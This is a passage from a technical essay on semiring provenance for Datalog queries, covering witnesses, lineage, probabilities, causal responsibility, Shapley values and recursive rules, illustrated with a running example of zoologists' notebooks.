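An auditor may ask what a conclusion rests on or what went into producing it, and these questions call for different records.

Minimal witnesses are useful for showing what a conclusion rests on, and a second party can check them without trusting the system that produced them. The checker runs the rules on only the sources in the witness and confirms that the conclusion appears, then leaves out one source at a time and confirms that it disappears in every case. Checking why-provenance can be much harder, because a set of sources may suffice for a conclusion without being the exact set that any derivation used. Bogaerts and colleagues cite a proof that, for Datalog, deciding whether a given set belongs to the why-provenance is NP-complete.

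Minimal witnesses can omit evidence that was used to derive a conclusion. Zack's long rule gave "cat, mouse" the polynomial p² + pq. Suppose Sue had copied the rat note, q, from a colleague's unpublished work without permission. The only minimal witness is {p}, so an auditor who saw nothing else would conclude that Zack's entry had no connection with the copied note, even though one of its two derivations used it. Lineage reveals the connection. Why-provenance, with its witnesses {p} and {p, q}, also shows that the entry would stand without the note, so the auditor can report the misuse without removing the entry.

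Absorption causes a different problem when the fault is in a rule. Suppose Zack lists hunting animals by two rules:

Hunter(x) :- Sue(x, y)

Hunter(x) :- Sue(x, y), Val(y, z)

The first rule accepts any animal that Sue has noted eating another. The second also requires a note by Val on the prey. "Cat" gets p + q from the first rule and pr + ps + qt from the second, and absorption reduces the total to p + q. If Zack later drops the first rule as too lax, "cat" still belongs in the table, but absorption has already deleted the derivations that now support it.

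One remedy is to give the rules tokens too, say a and b, and multiply each derivation's term by its rule's token. The polynomial is then ap + aq + bpr + bps + bqt. Absorption removes nothing from it because no term contains another. Setting a to 0 leaves the three derivations that use the second rule.

ProvSQL stores the most general record and reduces it on request, though Senellart acknowledges that this gives up many optimizations that a particular semiring would allow. In other settings, the full polynomial may be impractical. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* works mostly with why-provenance, minimal witnesses and lineage, because richer semirings cause difficulties when used to annotate ontologies (formal descriptions of categories and how they relate).

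Why-provenance is the best choice for an auditor who can have only one of those three records. The other two can be derived from it, and the counts and repeats it omits matter more for calculating prices and copy numbers than for deciding whether a suspect source was used.

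## Using a record: retraction, trust, probability and each source's share

A system that stores pr + qt for "cat, gray" and ps for "cat, red" can answer many questions about the two entries by substituting values for the tokens. The simplest value is 0, which stands for a source that has been removed.

### Withdrawing a source

When Val retracts both notes about mice, r and s become 0, which reduces pr + qt to qt and ps to 0. Database researchers call this deletion propagation. It gives the same result as running Zack's rule again on the shortened notebook, because replacing some tokens with 0 and keeping the rest is a homomorphism. (Truth maintenance systems follow up a retracted assumption in much the same way.)

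Setting a token to 1 means assuming that its source is reliable. Tannen describes 1 as the annotation for untracked data. If Zack trusts Sue completely, p and q become 1 and the polynomials become r + t and s, which show how each entry still depends on Val.

Substitution in ps can't account for a new source. If Val adds a note that rats are red, "cat, red" gains a second derivation, but ps has no token for the new note, so Zack has to run the rule on it.

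We can also use the record to find which notes would have to be removed before a conclusion lost all its support. Every term must lose at least one token, so removing "cat, gray" means removing either p or r, and either q or t. Of the four possible pairs, only the two that include p would also remove "cat, red". A conclusion's resilience is the size of the smallest set of notes whose removal would remove the conclusion, which is 2 for "cat, gray" and 1 for "cat, red". An overseer can read it as the fewest separate errors that would leave the conclusion without support.

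Resilience is harder to compute than the effect of a given retraction. According to *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries* (2026), the problem is in NP for every query made up of non-recursive rules without negation, and NP-hard for some of them. Checking a proposed set of deletions is quick, but finding the smallest set that works may require a long search.

### Clearance, confidence and price

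Tannen gives the five notes these values:

| | p | q | r | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | public | public | top secret | top secret | confidential |
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Price | $10 | $10 | $6 | $1 | $8 |

Each question about trust has its own semiring, and the same two polynomials serve for all of them:

| Question | + | · | 0 | 1 | "cat, gray" | "cat, red" |
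|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What clearance does a reader need? | lower level | higher level | a level above top secret | public | confidential | top secret |
| How good is the best derivation? | maximum | product | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| How good is the weakest note in the best derivation? | maximum | minimum | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| What does the cheapest derivation cost? | minimum | sum | infinite | $0 | $16 | $11 |

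The mouse derivation of "cat, gray" combines a public note with a top secret one, so it requires top secret clearance. The rat derivation combines a public note with a confidential one. A reader needs only one of the two derivations, so confidential clearance is enough. "Cat, red" has no alternative derivation that requires a lower clearance.

The extra level above top secret marks absent rows. Senellart lists a version without it, in which top secret serves as 0. Taken literally, that version treats a top secret note as missing, so "cat, red" would disappear from Zack's table.

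The second row of results uses the Viterbi semiring, which consists of the numbers from 0 to 1 with maximum as addition and the ordinary product as multiplication. The mouse derivation scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the rat derivation 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the result is 0.72. "Cat, red" gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The third row replaces the product with a minimum, which gives what Tannen calls the fuzzy logic semiring. The choice matters more as derivations get longer. A derivation that needs ten notes, each with a confidence of 0.9, scores about 0.35 by the product but 0.9 by the minimum. Neither the algebra nor the record determines which is the right idea of trust.

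Both rules use only the best derivation, so "Cat, gray" would score 0.72 even if Sue had never seen a cat eat a mouse. Letting a second derivation strengthen a conclusion requires probabilities.

### Probability and shared sources

Suppose each note is correct with a probability equal to its confidence score, independently of the others. The mouse derivation then has both its notes right with probability 0.54, and the rat derivation with probability 0.72. They have no note in common, so both fail with probability 0.46 × 0.28 = 0.1288. At least one of them holds with probability 0.8712, well above the 0.72 of the better derivation alone. (Strictly, this is the probability that the correct notes are enough to derive "cat, gray". Cats may also eat gray things that neither zoologist has written down.)

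The calculation was easy because the derivations were independent. For a case where they aren't, let Zack compile a second table, of meals whose prey appears in Val's notebook in some color:

Recorded(x, y) :- Sue(x, y), Val(y, z)

The entry "cat, mouse" has the polynomial pr + ps, since either of Val's notes on mice will do. Suppose Sue saw the cat at dusk, so p has a probability of only 0.5, while Val is fairly sure of both colors, so r and s each have a probability of 0.9. The entry holds if Sue's note is right and at least one of Val's is too, which has a probability of 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.495. Each derivation holds with probability 0.45, and treating the two as independent would give 1 − 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.6975. That is too high because both derivations need p, so the entry can't be more probable than p itself.

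The error grows with the number of derivations. With five color notes instead of two, the wrong method gives about 0.95, while the right answer is still just under 0.5. A conclusion can seem well supported even when all its derivations rest on one doubtful observation. The polynomial shows this shared dependence because p occurs in every term, while a list of derivations with a score beside each would not.

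The wrong method also breaks the distributive law. It multiplies probabilities for joint use and combines alternatives a and b as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This gives 0.495 for p(r + s) but 0.6975 for pr + ps, although the two expressions are the same polynomial. These operations therefore don't form a semiring, and the theorem that allows substitution into a stored polynomial doesn't apply to them. They do give the right answer when the sources are independent and each token occurs only once in the expression, as in p(r + s).

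Tokens show that rows depend on a shared source only if somebody has recorded it. If both of Sue's notes came from one field trip that she may have misreported, p and q are not independent, but pr + qt doesn't show this. Senellart's model handles such cases by letting a source row's annotation be a Boolean function of independent events. If w is the event that Sue reported the trip correctly, with a probability of 0.9, and p and q both stand for w, then pr + qt becomes w(r + t), and the probability of "cat, gray" falls from 0.8712 to 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.828.

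### Why exact probabilities are hard to compute

Many polynomials can't be rewritten with each token occurring once. Senellart gives the general definition, in which each way of making the tokens true or false is a case. The probability of a case is the product of the probabilities of its token values, and the probability of the conclusion is the sum over the cases in which it holds. With n tokens there are 2ⁿ cases, so pr + ps has eight, and the conclusion holds in three of them.

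If each of the n tokens has a probability of one half, all 2ⁿ cases are equally likely, and the probability of the conclusion is the number of cases in which it holds divided by 2ⁿ. For pr + qt, it is 7/16. Computing such probabilities exactly therefore lets us count the solutions of logical formulas. Counting problems of this kind make up the class #P, and nobody expects an efficient algorithm for the hardest of them. Senellart separates computing the record, which takes time polynomial in the size of the data, from finding its probability, which is #P-hard in general.

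How hard it is depends on the rule. Dalvi and Suciu found the dividing line for rules that use no table more than once, and Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, describe it. Take any two variables that do not appear on the rule's left-hand side, and compare the conditions that mention them. If one set of conditions always contains the other or has nothing in common with it, the rule is hierarchical, and its probabilities take only polynomial time. Zack's rules are hierarchical. The following rule, which raises an alarm if any endangered animal eats any poisoned one, is not:

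Alarm() :- Endangered(x), Sue(x, y), Poisoned(y)

Here x occurs in the first two conditions and y in the last two, so the set of conditions containing x overlaps the set containing y, but neither set contains the other. One endangered animal can eat several poisoned ones, and one poisoned animal can be prey to several endangered ones. The derivations then share notes in overlapping ways, and factoring out a common note doesn't remove all the sharing.

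There are several practical ways around the problem. Sampling always works, though Senellart describes it as fairly slow. It draws the tokens at random many times and counts how often the conclusion holds. Data shaped like a tree, or nearly so, allows exact computation in reasonable time.

Otherwise, a program called a knowledge compiler can try to rewrite the record so that the parts of every "and" have no tokens in common and no two parts of an "or" can be true together. Probabilities then multiply at each "and" and add at each "or". For pr + ps, the rewritten condition is "p, and either r, or s without r". Its probability is 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.495. Evaluating the new form takes time proportional to its length, but it may be far longer than the original. ProvSQL takes this approach.

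### Causes and responsibility

An overseer with limited time to check sources needs to know which to check first. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) describes a user who asks a film database for the genres of all movies by "Burton", meaning Tim Burton. The answer includes fantasy and horror, which the user expects, but also music and musical. Those two genres trace back to 137 source rows, too many to read through.

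Their remedy adapts Halpern and Pearl's account of causation. The user first divides the source facts into those in question and those taken for granted. A questioned fact is a *counterfactual cause* of a result if the result disappears without it. It is an *actual cause* if removing some set of other questioned facts, called a contingency, preserves the result but makes the fact a counterfactual cause. The fact's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency.

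For pr + ps, removing p alone removes the conclusion, so p has responsibility 1. Removing r removes the conclusion only if s is also removed, so r and s each have responsibility 1/2. Each of the four notes behind "cat, gray" also has responsibility 1/2.

For the musicals, four rows score highest, at 1/3: the film *Sweeney Todd* and the directors David, Humphrey and Tim Burton. The user can see from these that one Burton did make a musical and that the query failed to separate him from two namesakes. The film *Manon Lescaut* scores only 1/5, because it becomes decisive only after removing two other films by Humphrey Burton and the directors David and Tim Burton.

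Finding the actual causes is easy once the record exists. Setting the tokens of the facts taken for granted to true and then applying absorption leaves exactly the tokens of the actual causes. The rat note that Zack's long copying rule brought into the record of "cat, mouse" is therefore not a cause of that entry.

Responsibility takes more work to compute. For a rule like Zack's, Meliou and colleagues treat the search for a contingency as a network-cutting problem. Each note is a pipe and each derivation is a path through the pipes, so "cat, gray" has one path through the mouse and another through the rat. To find the responsibility of r, they keep the mouse path open and count the fewest cuts that block every other path. One cut is enough, so the responsibility of r is 1/2. Efficient algorithms for such problems have existed for decades.

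For other rules, such as one that joins three tables in a triangle, the problem is NP-hard. Meliou and colleagues also classified every rule that uses no table twice as easy or hard, but *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* (2026) reports that Freire and colleagues later corrected this classification. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) reports that, for queries made of several non-recursive rules, deciding whether a fact is a cause is tractable, while deciding whether its responsibility exceeds a given bound is NP-complete.

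According to *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026), minimal witnesses determine exactly which facts are causes, how responsible each one is and which deletions a conclusion survives, even when the rules are recursive. With recursion, however, a single fixed program can have witnesses of any size, and exponentially many of them.

### The Shapley value of a source

Responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest contingency, which can produce odd rankings. Livshits and colleagues discuss a road map with three routes from a to b, made up of one, two and three roads respectively, so the polynomial is e₁ + e₂e₃ + e₄e₅e₆. Every road has responsibility 1/3, because making any of them decisive means blocking the other two routes. Yet e₁ connects a to b by itself, while e₄ does so only together with e₅ and e₆.

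They propose the Shapley value instead, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the source facts and the prize is the conclusion. If the facts arrive one at a time in random order, a fact's Shapley value is the probability that its arrival first makes the conclusion derivable. On the road map, e₁ gets 35/60, e₂ and e₃ get 8/60 each, and the other three roads get 3/60 each.

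For pr + ps, there are six orders to consider:

| Order of arrival | Fact that completes a derivation |
|---|---|
| p, r, s | r |
| p, s, r | s |
| r, p, s | p |
| s, p, r | p |
| r, s, p | p |
| s, r, p | p |

The shares are therefore 2/3 for p and 1/6 each for r and s. They add up to 1, as Shapley values always do for a conclusion that does not follow from the facts taken for granted alone. No share is negative here, since under rules without negation an extra fact never removes a conclusion. (Evidence that counts *against* a theory needs a different treatment.)

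The Banzhaf value is similar to the Shapley value but does not depend on the order in which facts arrive. A fact's Banzhaf value is the fraction of all combinations of the other facts in which adding it makes the conclusion derivable. For pr + ps, the value is 3/4 for p and 1/4 each for r and s, which do not add up to 1. On the road map, it ranks the roads in the same order as the Shapley value.

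Computing exact Shapley values is about as hard as computing exact probabilities. Livshits and colleagues proved that, for rules that use no table twice, both tasks take polynomial time if the rule is hierarchical and are as hard as the problems in #P if it isn't. *A Unifying Algorithm for Hierarchical Queries* (2025) handles both with one algorithm, using different annotations for each. For hard rules, a program can estimate Shapley values by shuffling the facts repeatedly and counting how often each one completes a derivation. Livshits and colleagues showed that, for any fixed non-recursive query without negation, this gives a good relative estimate in polynomial time, because a nonzero Shapley value can't be extremely small.

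Exact values can now be computed for most real records. *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering* (Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to reduce the computation. First, interchangeable tokens, such as r and s in pr + ps, have the same value, so it only needs to be computed once. Second, Banzhaf values can be calculated from probabilities. If the sources are independent, the probability of pr + ps is p(r + s − rs). A token's Banzhaf value is the slope of this probability with respect to that token when every token is at one half, which is 3/4 for p and 1/4 for r. A single backward pass through a compiled record gives all the slopes, and a similar calculation gives the Shapley values.

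They tested the method on nearly a million records that ProvSQL had produced from 301 queries, with a limit of one hour per record. On the film database IMDb, the program found all the Shapley values for 99.89% of the records. On a standard business benchmark, where the largest record had 139,095 tokens, it did so for 91.52%. These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because the failures cluster in certain queries. It finished every record for 87% of the IMDb queries but only 58% of the benchmark's. Banzhaf values were easier to compute, taking a median of about a millisecond per record. The method also covers queries that compute totals and maxima, for which no practical program existed before.

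Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, doubt that the Shapley value is the right number to compute. The usual argument for it is that no other way of dividing a prize satisfies Shapley's axioms. They reply that those axioms concern numerical prizes, and that some of them, such as the requirement that the shares always total 1, lose their justification when the prize is a conclusion that either holds or doesn't. If Val adds a note about brown mice, p's share in "cat, mouse" rises from 2/3 to 3/4 and r's falls from 1/6 to 1/12, although r supports the entry exactly as before. In one of their examples, removing two facts reverses the ranking of two others that share no minimal witness with the removed ones.

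Their alternative gives a source credit for each minimal witness it belongs to, and less credit for larger witnesses. In the simplest version, each member of a witness of size k gets 1/k. For pr + ps, p gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, while r and s get 1/2 each. Adding a note on brown mice would raise p to 3/2 and leave r and s unchanged. These scores can be computed in polynomial time for every fixed query made up of non-recursive rules without negation, including those for which the usual Shapley value is hard to compute. One drawback is that a source that belongs to three witnesses of size two outranks one that is enough for the conclusion on its own. Bienvenu and colleagues see no conceptual reason to prefer either approach as an explanation, and recommend theirs because it is easier to understand and compute. *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (2026) extends both approaches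 to rules with negation.

### Joint and alternative sources behind the same share

None of these numbers shows how the sources work together. The polynomial for "Cat, red" is ps, and each note has a Shapley value and a Banzhaf value of 1/2. If either note had been enough on its own, the polynomial would have been p + s, but both values would still have been 1/2 for each note. Losing Sue's note removes the conclusion only in the first case.

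The other measures distinguish ps from p + s but give equal scores in other cases that differ. Responsibility gives each note 1 in ps and 1/2 in p + s, but it also gives 1/2 to each of the four notes in pr + qt, where no note is enough alone. The scores of Bienvenu and colleagues are 1/2 for each note in ps, 1 in p + s, and 1/2 again in pr + qt. An overseer who saw only the Bienvenu scores could not tell ps, which loses its support if either note is wrong, from pr + qt, which can survive the loss of any one note.

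A system computes the scores from the record and can keep the record afterwards, so the objection is decisive only if the scores replace it. Someone who wants to know how p and s are related can set p to 0 and recompute the share of s. It drops to 0 if the conclusion needed both notes and rises to 1 if either was enough. Reading the polynomial is quicker when there are only two notes, but for the 127 rows behind the genre "music", a ranking helps the overseer choose which rows to examine. The terms that contain those rows then show what would happen if the rows were wrong.

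## Recursive rules and infinitely many derivations

Zack's first rule looks only one step down the food chain. To list everything that a cat eats, directly or inside its prey, Zack needs a rule that uses its own output:

Chain(x, y) :- Sue(x, y)

Chain(x, y) :- Chain(x, z), Chain(z, y)

The first rule turns each of Sue's notes into a chain, and the second joins two chains that share an animal. The four table operations can't build chains of any length on their own, because any fixed combination of them can only build chains up to some fixed length.

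Sue's two notes about cats give only finitely many derivations, since neither mice nor rats eat anything in the notebook. Suppose Sue adds a note that rats eat rats and gives it the token k. "Cat, rat" still follows from q alone, but it also follows from q and k together, because the cat may have eaten a rat that had eaten a rat. Zack can use k any number of times, and each additional use gives further derivations. The finished table has only three rows, but two of them ("cat, rat" and "rat, rat") have infinitely many derivation trees. A provenance polynomial is a sum over derivation trees, so for these two rows the sum is infinite.

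### One equation per derived fact

Green and colleagues kept this sum over derivation trees as the definition for recursive rules. Since nobody can list infinitely many trees, they give each derived fact an unknown and write an equation for the last step of its derivations. Their example applies the two rules above to five facts about the letters a to d. (The tokens are again unrelated to the zoologists' notes.)

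| Source fact | Token | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | m | 2 |
| a, c | n | 3 |
| c, b | p | 2 |
| b, d | r | 1 |
| d, d | s | 1 |

If we draw each fact as an arrow from its first letter to its second, the rules derive every pair of letters connected by a route. The arrow from d to itself is the loop.

| Derived fact | Equation |
|---|---|
| a, b | x = m + yz |
| a, c | y = n |
| c, b | z = p |
| b, d | u = r + uv |
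| d, d | v = s + v² |

(The rules also derive "a, d" and "c, d", whose derivations enter the same loop.) A single token on the right comes from the first rule, and a product comes from the second. For instance, a derivation of "a, b" can finish either by taking it directly from the source or by joining "a, c" with "c, b".

Substitution solves the first three equations. It gives x = m + np, so "a, b" has 2 + 3 · 2 = 8 copies. It doesn't work for v, which appears on both sides. Instead, we start with v = 0, put that into the right-hand side to get a better value, put the better value in again, and so on:

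| Round | Value of v |
|---|---|
| 1 | s |
| 2 | s + s² |
| 3 | s + s² + 2s³ + s⁴ |
| 4 | s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 6s⁵ + 6s⁶ + 4s⁷ + s⁸ |

Each round allows the trees one more layer of rule applications. A tree that uses s three times has at most three layers, so the coefficient of s³ is final after round 3, and likewise for the other powers. The values approach

v = s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 14s⁵ + …

Exponents and coefficients have the same meaning as in a polynomial, so the term 2s³ means that two trees use s three times. Both trees end by joining "d, d" with "d, d", but in one the left-hand "d, d" is the result of an earlier join, and in the other the right-hand one is. When a tree uses s four times, the last join can split the uses as 1 + 3, 2 + 2 or 3 + 1, which gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 trees. In general, the coefficient of sⁿ⁺¹ is (2n)!/(n!(n + 1)!), the nth Catalan number, which is also the number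 of ways to bracket a product of n + 1 factors.

Once we have v, the equation for "b, d" gives

u = r + rs + 2rs² + 5rs³ + …

Zack's "cat, rat" has the same series, with q in place of r and k in place of s.

The coefficients depend heavily on how Zack words the rules. Suppose the second rule extends a chain by one of Sue's notes at a time:

Chain(x, y) :- Sue(x, z), Chain(z, y)

The table has the same three rows as before, but the equation for a loop becomes v = s + sv, and its solution is s + s² + s³ + … with every coefficient equal to 1. The earlier coefficients 2, 5 and 14 count the possible orders of joining, and the new rule permits only one order. An auditor should not read those coefficients as strength of evidence, and the same is true of the extra term in Zack's long copying rule.

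### Infinite sums and power series

Infinite sums aren't defined in every semiring. With one copy of s, the rounds above give v the values 1, 2, 5, 26 and 677, which keep growing and have no whole-number limit. Green and colleagues therefore require the semiring to be ω-continuous (ω, or omega, is the symbol for the endless sequence of whole numbers).

The definition starts from an order in which a ≤ b if adding some element to a gives b. Two different elements can't each be below the other. Every rising sequence must have a least upper bound, the smallest element that is at least as large as every member of the sequence. Addition and multiplication must preserve these bounds. For example, adding a to every member of a sequence must add a to its bound. We can then define an infinite sum as the least upper bound of its partial sums. The order of the terms doesn't affect the result, and the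 distributive law still holds.

The earlier semirings of truth values, events, minimal witnesses over finitely many tokens, and lowest prices already meet these conditions. Whole numbers meet them once we add an element ∞ with ∞ · 0 = 0, and "D, d" then has ∞ copies.

Polynomials are not enough for two reasons. A sum over trees may contain infinitely many different terms, as v does, or infinitely many copies of the same term. The second case occurs when rules derive two facts from each other with no other condition, so that a tree can repeat the cycle any number of times without using another source fact.

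A *formal power series* allows for both. It assigns every product of tokens a coefficient, which may be any whole number or ∞, and infinitely many coefficients may be nonzero. The series is "formal" because it is just this list of coefficients, which need not be added up. The semiring of these series, written N∞X, is ω-continuous, and it contains the provenance polynomials as the series with finitely many terms and finite coefficients.

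The factorization theorem still holds (Theorem 6.4 in the 2007 paper). For any Datalog query without negation and any commutative ω-continuous semiring K, running the query on tokens in N∞X and then substituting values from K gives the same result as running the query on those values directly.

The substitution has to preserve least upper bounds as well as addition, multiplication, 0 and 1. Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample for substitutions that don't preserve least upper bounds in *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog*. They add a second, larger infinity to the whole numbers and use the map that sends ∞ to the larger one and leaves finite numbers alone. This map is a homomorphism, but if a fact has infinitely many derivations, each with value 1, applying the map after the query gives the larger infinity, while applying it before the query changes nothing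 and gives the smaller one.

A program can't store an infinite series term by term, but it can still compute some of its properties. Green and colleagues give one algorithm that decides whether a fact's series is a polynomial and, if so, computes it, and another that finds the coefficient of any chosen term, even when it is ∞. With the second, an auditor can find that "b, d" has 5 derivations that use r once and s three times. The auditor can also retract s by setting it to 0, which reduces u to r and v to 0.

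### How absorption makes the record finite

The infinite series makes little sense as an answer to what "cat, rat" depends on. Sue saw a cat eat a rat, and derivations that also use rats eating rats add nothing to that evidence. The absorption law, a + ab = a, removes the redundant terms, reducing u to r and v to s.

This works for every loop. If a fact appears below itself in a derivation tree, the subtree at the upper occurrence can be replaced with the subtree at the lower one. The result is a smaller tree for the same conclusion, and it uses no source fact more often than the old tree did. Its term therefore divides the old term, and absorption deletes the old one. This leaves only the terms of trees in which no fact appears below itself. There are finitely many such trees, because no branch can be longer than the number of different facts.

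Here is the provenance of "b, d" in each of the coarser records:

| Record | "b, d" |
|---|---|
| Full power series | r + rs + 2rs² + 5rs³ + … |
| Without coefficients (B[X], extended to series) | r + rs + rs² + rs³ + … |
| Without exponents (Trio(X), with ∞ added) | r + ∞rs |
| Why-provenance | {r}, {r, s} |
| Sorp(X) | r |
| Minimal witnesses | {r} |
| Lineage | {r, s} |

Why-provenance and lineage are finite without absorption because a finite database has finitely many sets of source facts. They also keep s, which absorption drops.

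Most of the applications still work with absorption. Going round a loop can't lower the clearance a derivation requires, and it can't raise a product of confidence scores, since none of them exceeds 1. It also can't make a derivation cheaper, unless a source in the loop has a negative price, such as a rebate, in which case every further trip would save money. Retraction, probabilities, causes, resilience and Shapley values depend only on which sets of sources suffice for the conclusion, so minimal witnesses are enough for all of them.

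Green and colleagues adapted their tree-listing algorithm to this case. It keeps a new tree for a fact only if the tree improves on those already found, so it always stops. With this change, recursive rules work on conditional tables and probabilistic databases, where earlier methods could run forever.

Copy counts are lost, but it isn't clear that this matters. Bourgaux and colleagues remark that an infinite number of copies may be neither natural nor informative.

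### Which trees should count

They go further and question the sum over all trees itself. Datalog has three classical definitions, based on models, on repeated application of the rules, and on derivation trees. These agree about which facts follow, but they can disagree about annotations, and some existing systems already compute something other than the all-tree sum. Bourgaux and colleagues compare several candidates:

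| Definition | What it uses | Related practice |
|---|---|---|
| All trees | every derivation tree | applying all the rules again and again until nothing changes |
| Non-recursive trees | trees in which no fact appears below itself | graph query languages that can restrict results to simple paths |
| Minimal-depth trees | the shallowest trees for the conclusion | stopping as soon as the conclusion appears |
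| Hereditary minimal-depth trees | trees in which every fact has the shallowest possible derivation | "seminaive" evaluation, which derives each fact only once |
| Models | the smallest annotations that satisfy every rule | work on data exchange and ontologies |

One of their examples separates the tree-based definitions without any recursion:

A(x) :- B(x), C(x)

B(x) :- D(x)

C(x) :- E(x)

E(x) :- F(x)

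The database contains C, D, E and F for a single object, with the tokens c, d, e and f. C and E are sources, although the rules could also derive them. Every tree for A derives B from D, but C may come directly from the source, from the source E, or from an E derived from F. The sum is cd + de + df, whether it is taken over all trees or only non-recursive ones. The third tree is one layer deeper than the others, so the minimal-depth definition gives cd + de. The hereditary version gives only cd, because the shallowest derivation of C is the source fact itself.

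Suppose somebody withdraws c. A still follows from d and e, and from d and f, but substituting 0 for c in the hereditary record cd gives 0, as if A had lost all its support. If somebody withdraws both c and e, the minimal-depth record cd + de also gives 0, although A still follows from d and f.

The other definitions give different results when rules form loops. In the first row below, A is a source fact with token x, and the rules derive A from B and B from A. In the second row, A and B are source facts with tokens x and y, and one rule derives A from A and B together.

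| Rules | All trees | Models | Non-recursive trees | Both minimal-depth versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A from B, B from A | ∞x | x | x | x |
| A from A and B | x + xy + xy² + … | x + xy + xy² + … | x | x |

Bourgaux and colleagues study two definitions based on models, which agree in this table but differ on copy counts. Suppose one rule derives a fact from a source with two copies, and another derives it from a source with three. The sum over all trees is 5. The first definition treats each rule as setting a minimum, so it gives 3. The second collects the fact's distinct annotations in a set and adds them at the end, so it gives 5. If both sources have two copies, both definitions give 2. The sum over tokens is x + y in either case, and evaluating it at 2 and 2 gives 4. So neither model-based definition allows us to compute once and evaluate later in every semiring.

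Non-recursive trees do best in Bourgaux and colleagues' comparison, satisfying every property examined, including agreement with the polynomials for non-recursive rules, correct results after deletions, and compatibility with every homomorphism. They also work in any commutative semiring, ω-continuous or not. However, this definition doesn't match any of the standard evaluation procedures. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can build a compact circuit for its records in N∞X, whereas both minimal-depth versions always have circuits of polynomial size.

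In absorptive semirings, the all-tree, non-recursive and model-based definitions all give the same result, so the dispute mostly disappears. I think this is a good reason to audit with minimal witnesses wherever the rules are recursive. The minimal-depth definitions are the exception. A shallow tree helps explain a result to someone debugging a program, and engines such as Soufflé store only such trees, but a system that used them to handle retractions could discard conclusions that still had support.

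### Deciding whether a set is a witness

When rules are recursive, it can be surprisingly hard to tell whether a given set of source facts belongs to the why-provenance of a conclusion. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with five facts about which places are accessible. The first makes place a accessible. The next three make b, c and d, respectively, accessible if a is. The fifth makes a accessible if both b and c are.

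The conclusion "d is accessible" has infinitely many derivation trees but only two witnesses. One consists of the fact that a is accessible and the fact leading from a to d. The other consists of all five facts and comes from trees that go from a to b and c, then back to a, then to d. Absorption would delete the larger witness, but why-provenance keeps it because some tree has exactly those five facts at its leaves.

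Calautti and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether a conclusion has a derivation tree whose leaves are exactly a given set of facts from the database. They keep the rules fixed and ask how the difficulty grows with the data. They prove that the problem is in NP for every Datalog query without negation, and NP-complete for some. By contrast, deciding whether the conclusion follows from a given set takes only polynomial time. The extra difficulty comes from requiring the tree to use every fact in the set.

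A tree with the right leaves may be far too large to write down, so the proof that the problem is in NP uses a smaller representation. The proof first shows that a tree of limited depth with the same leaves always exists, then limits the number of different ways in which the tree derives any one fact, and finally draws repeated parts only once. The result is a network of polynomial size that a program can check quickly.

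The hardness half of the proof translates the logic problem 3-SAT into a question about witnesses for one fixed query. The query uses only linear recursion, which means each rule has at most one derived fact on its right-hand side. Zack's second version of the chain rules is also linear, so rewriting rules in that form does not avoid the hardness in general.

One might hope to make the problem easier by excluding odd trees. Calautti and colleagues report that limiting the trees to non-recursive or minimal-depth ones leaves the complexity unchanged. They also propose *unambiguous* trees, in which every occurrence of a fact has the same derivation. Suppose that c is accessible from a and also from b, both a and b are accessible outright, and a rule uses c twice to reach d. An ordinary tree may derive one occurrence of c from a and the other from b, so the set of all five facts counts as a witness.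 Unambiguous trees must choose, which leaves two smaller witnesses, one through a and one through b. These are better explanations, but recognizing them is still NP-complete. (They do make the problem much more manageable for the programs that solve logical formulas in practice.)

Two other restrictions make the problem easier. The first is to disallow recursion. A single fixed query over the candidate set then decides whether it is a witness, so the problem is in AC⁰, one of the lowest complexity classes. The second is to accept only minimal witnesses. Calautti, Livshits and colleagues (2024), in *Below and Above Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, proved that this makes the problem tractable even for recursive rules. It is tractable because the earlier test for minimal witnesses runs the rules once on the whole set and once with each fact left out, so a set of n facts takes n + 1 runs,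 each in polynomial time.

The 2024 paper also considers a record that extends why-provenance with how often each source fact occurs in a witness. Keeping these counts makes the decision problem no harder, except in one case that is PSPACE-complete. Bogaerts and colleagues showed that the basic problem also remains NP-complete when rules include negation.

### Too many witnesses to read

Recursion can produce an enormous number of minimal witnesses, even if each one is easy to check. Every minimal witness of an entry in Zack's first table has two notes, because the rule has two conditions. Any fixed set of non-recursive rules similarly limits the size of a minimal witness, so the number of witnesses grows only polynomially with the data.

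*Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* gives a small network in which this fails for the linear chain rules. The network has r layers of two points each between a start and a finish, with arrows from every point to every point in the next layer, for a total of 4r arrows. A route picks one of two points in each layer, so there are 2ʳ routes, and each is a minimal witness of r + 1 arrows. With 30 layers, 120 source facts give more than a billion witnesses. Rewriting the rules wouldn't reduce the number, since equivalent programs have the same minimal witnesses. *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) starts from the same difficulty and studies which programs allow compact storage.

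An auditor can often get the answer without listing the witnesses. For chains between two different points, the resilience of the conclusion is the smallest number of arrows whose removal cuts every route. Standard network algorithms find this number quickly. In the layered network it is 2, because only two arrows leave the start, so two errors are enough to leave the conclusion without support despite its billion routes. For recursive rules in general, finding the resilience is NP-hard.

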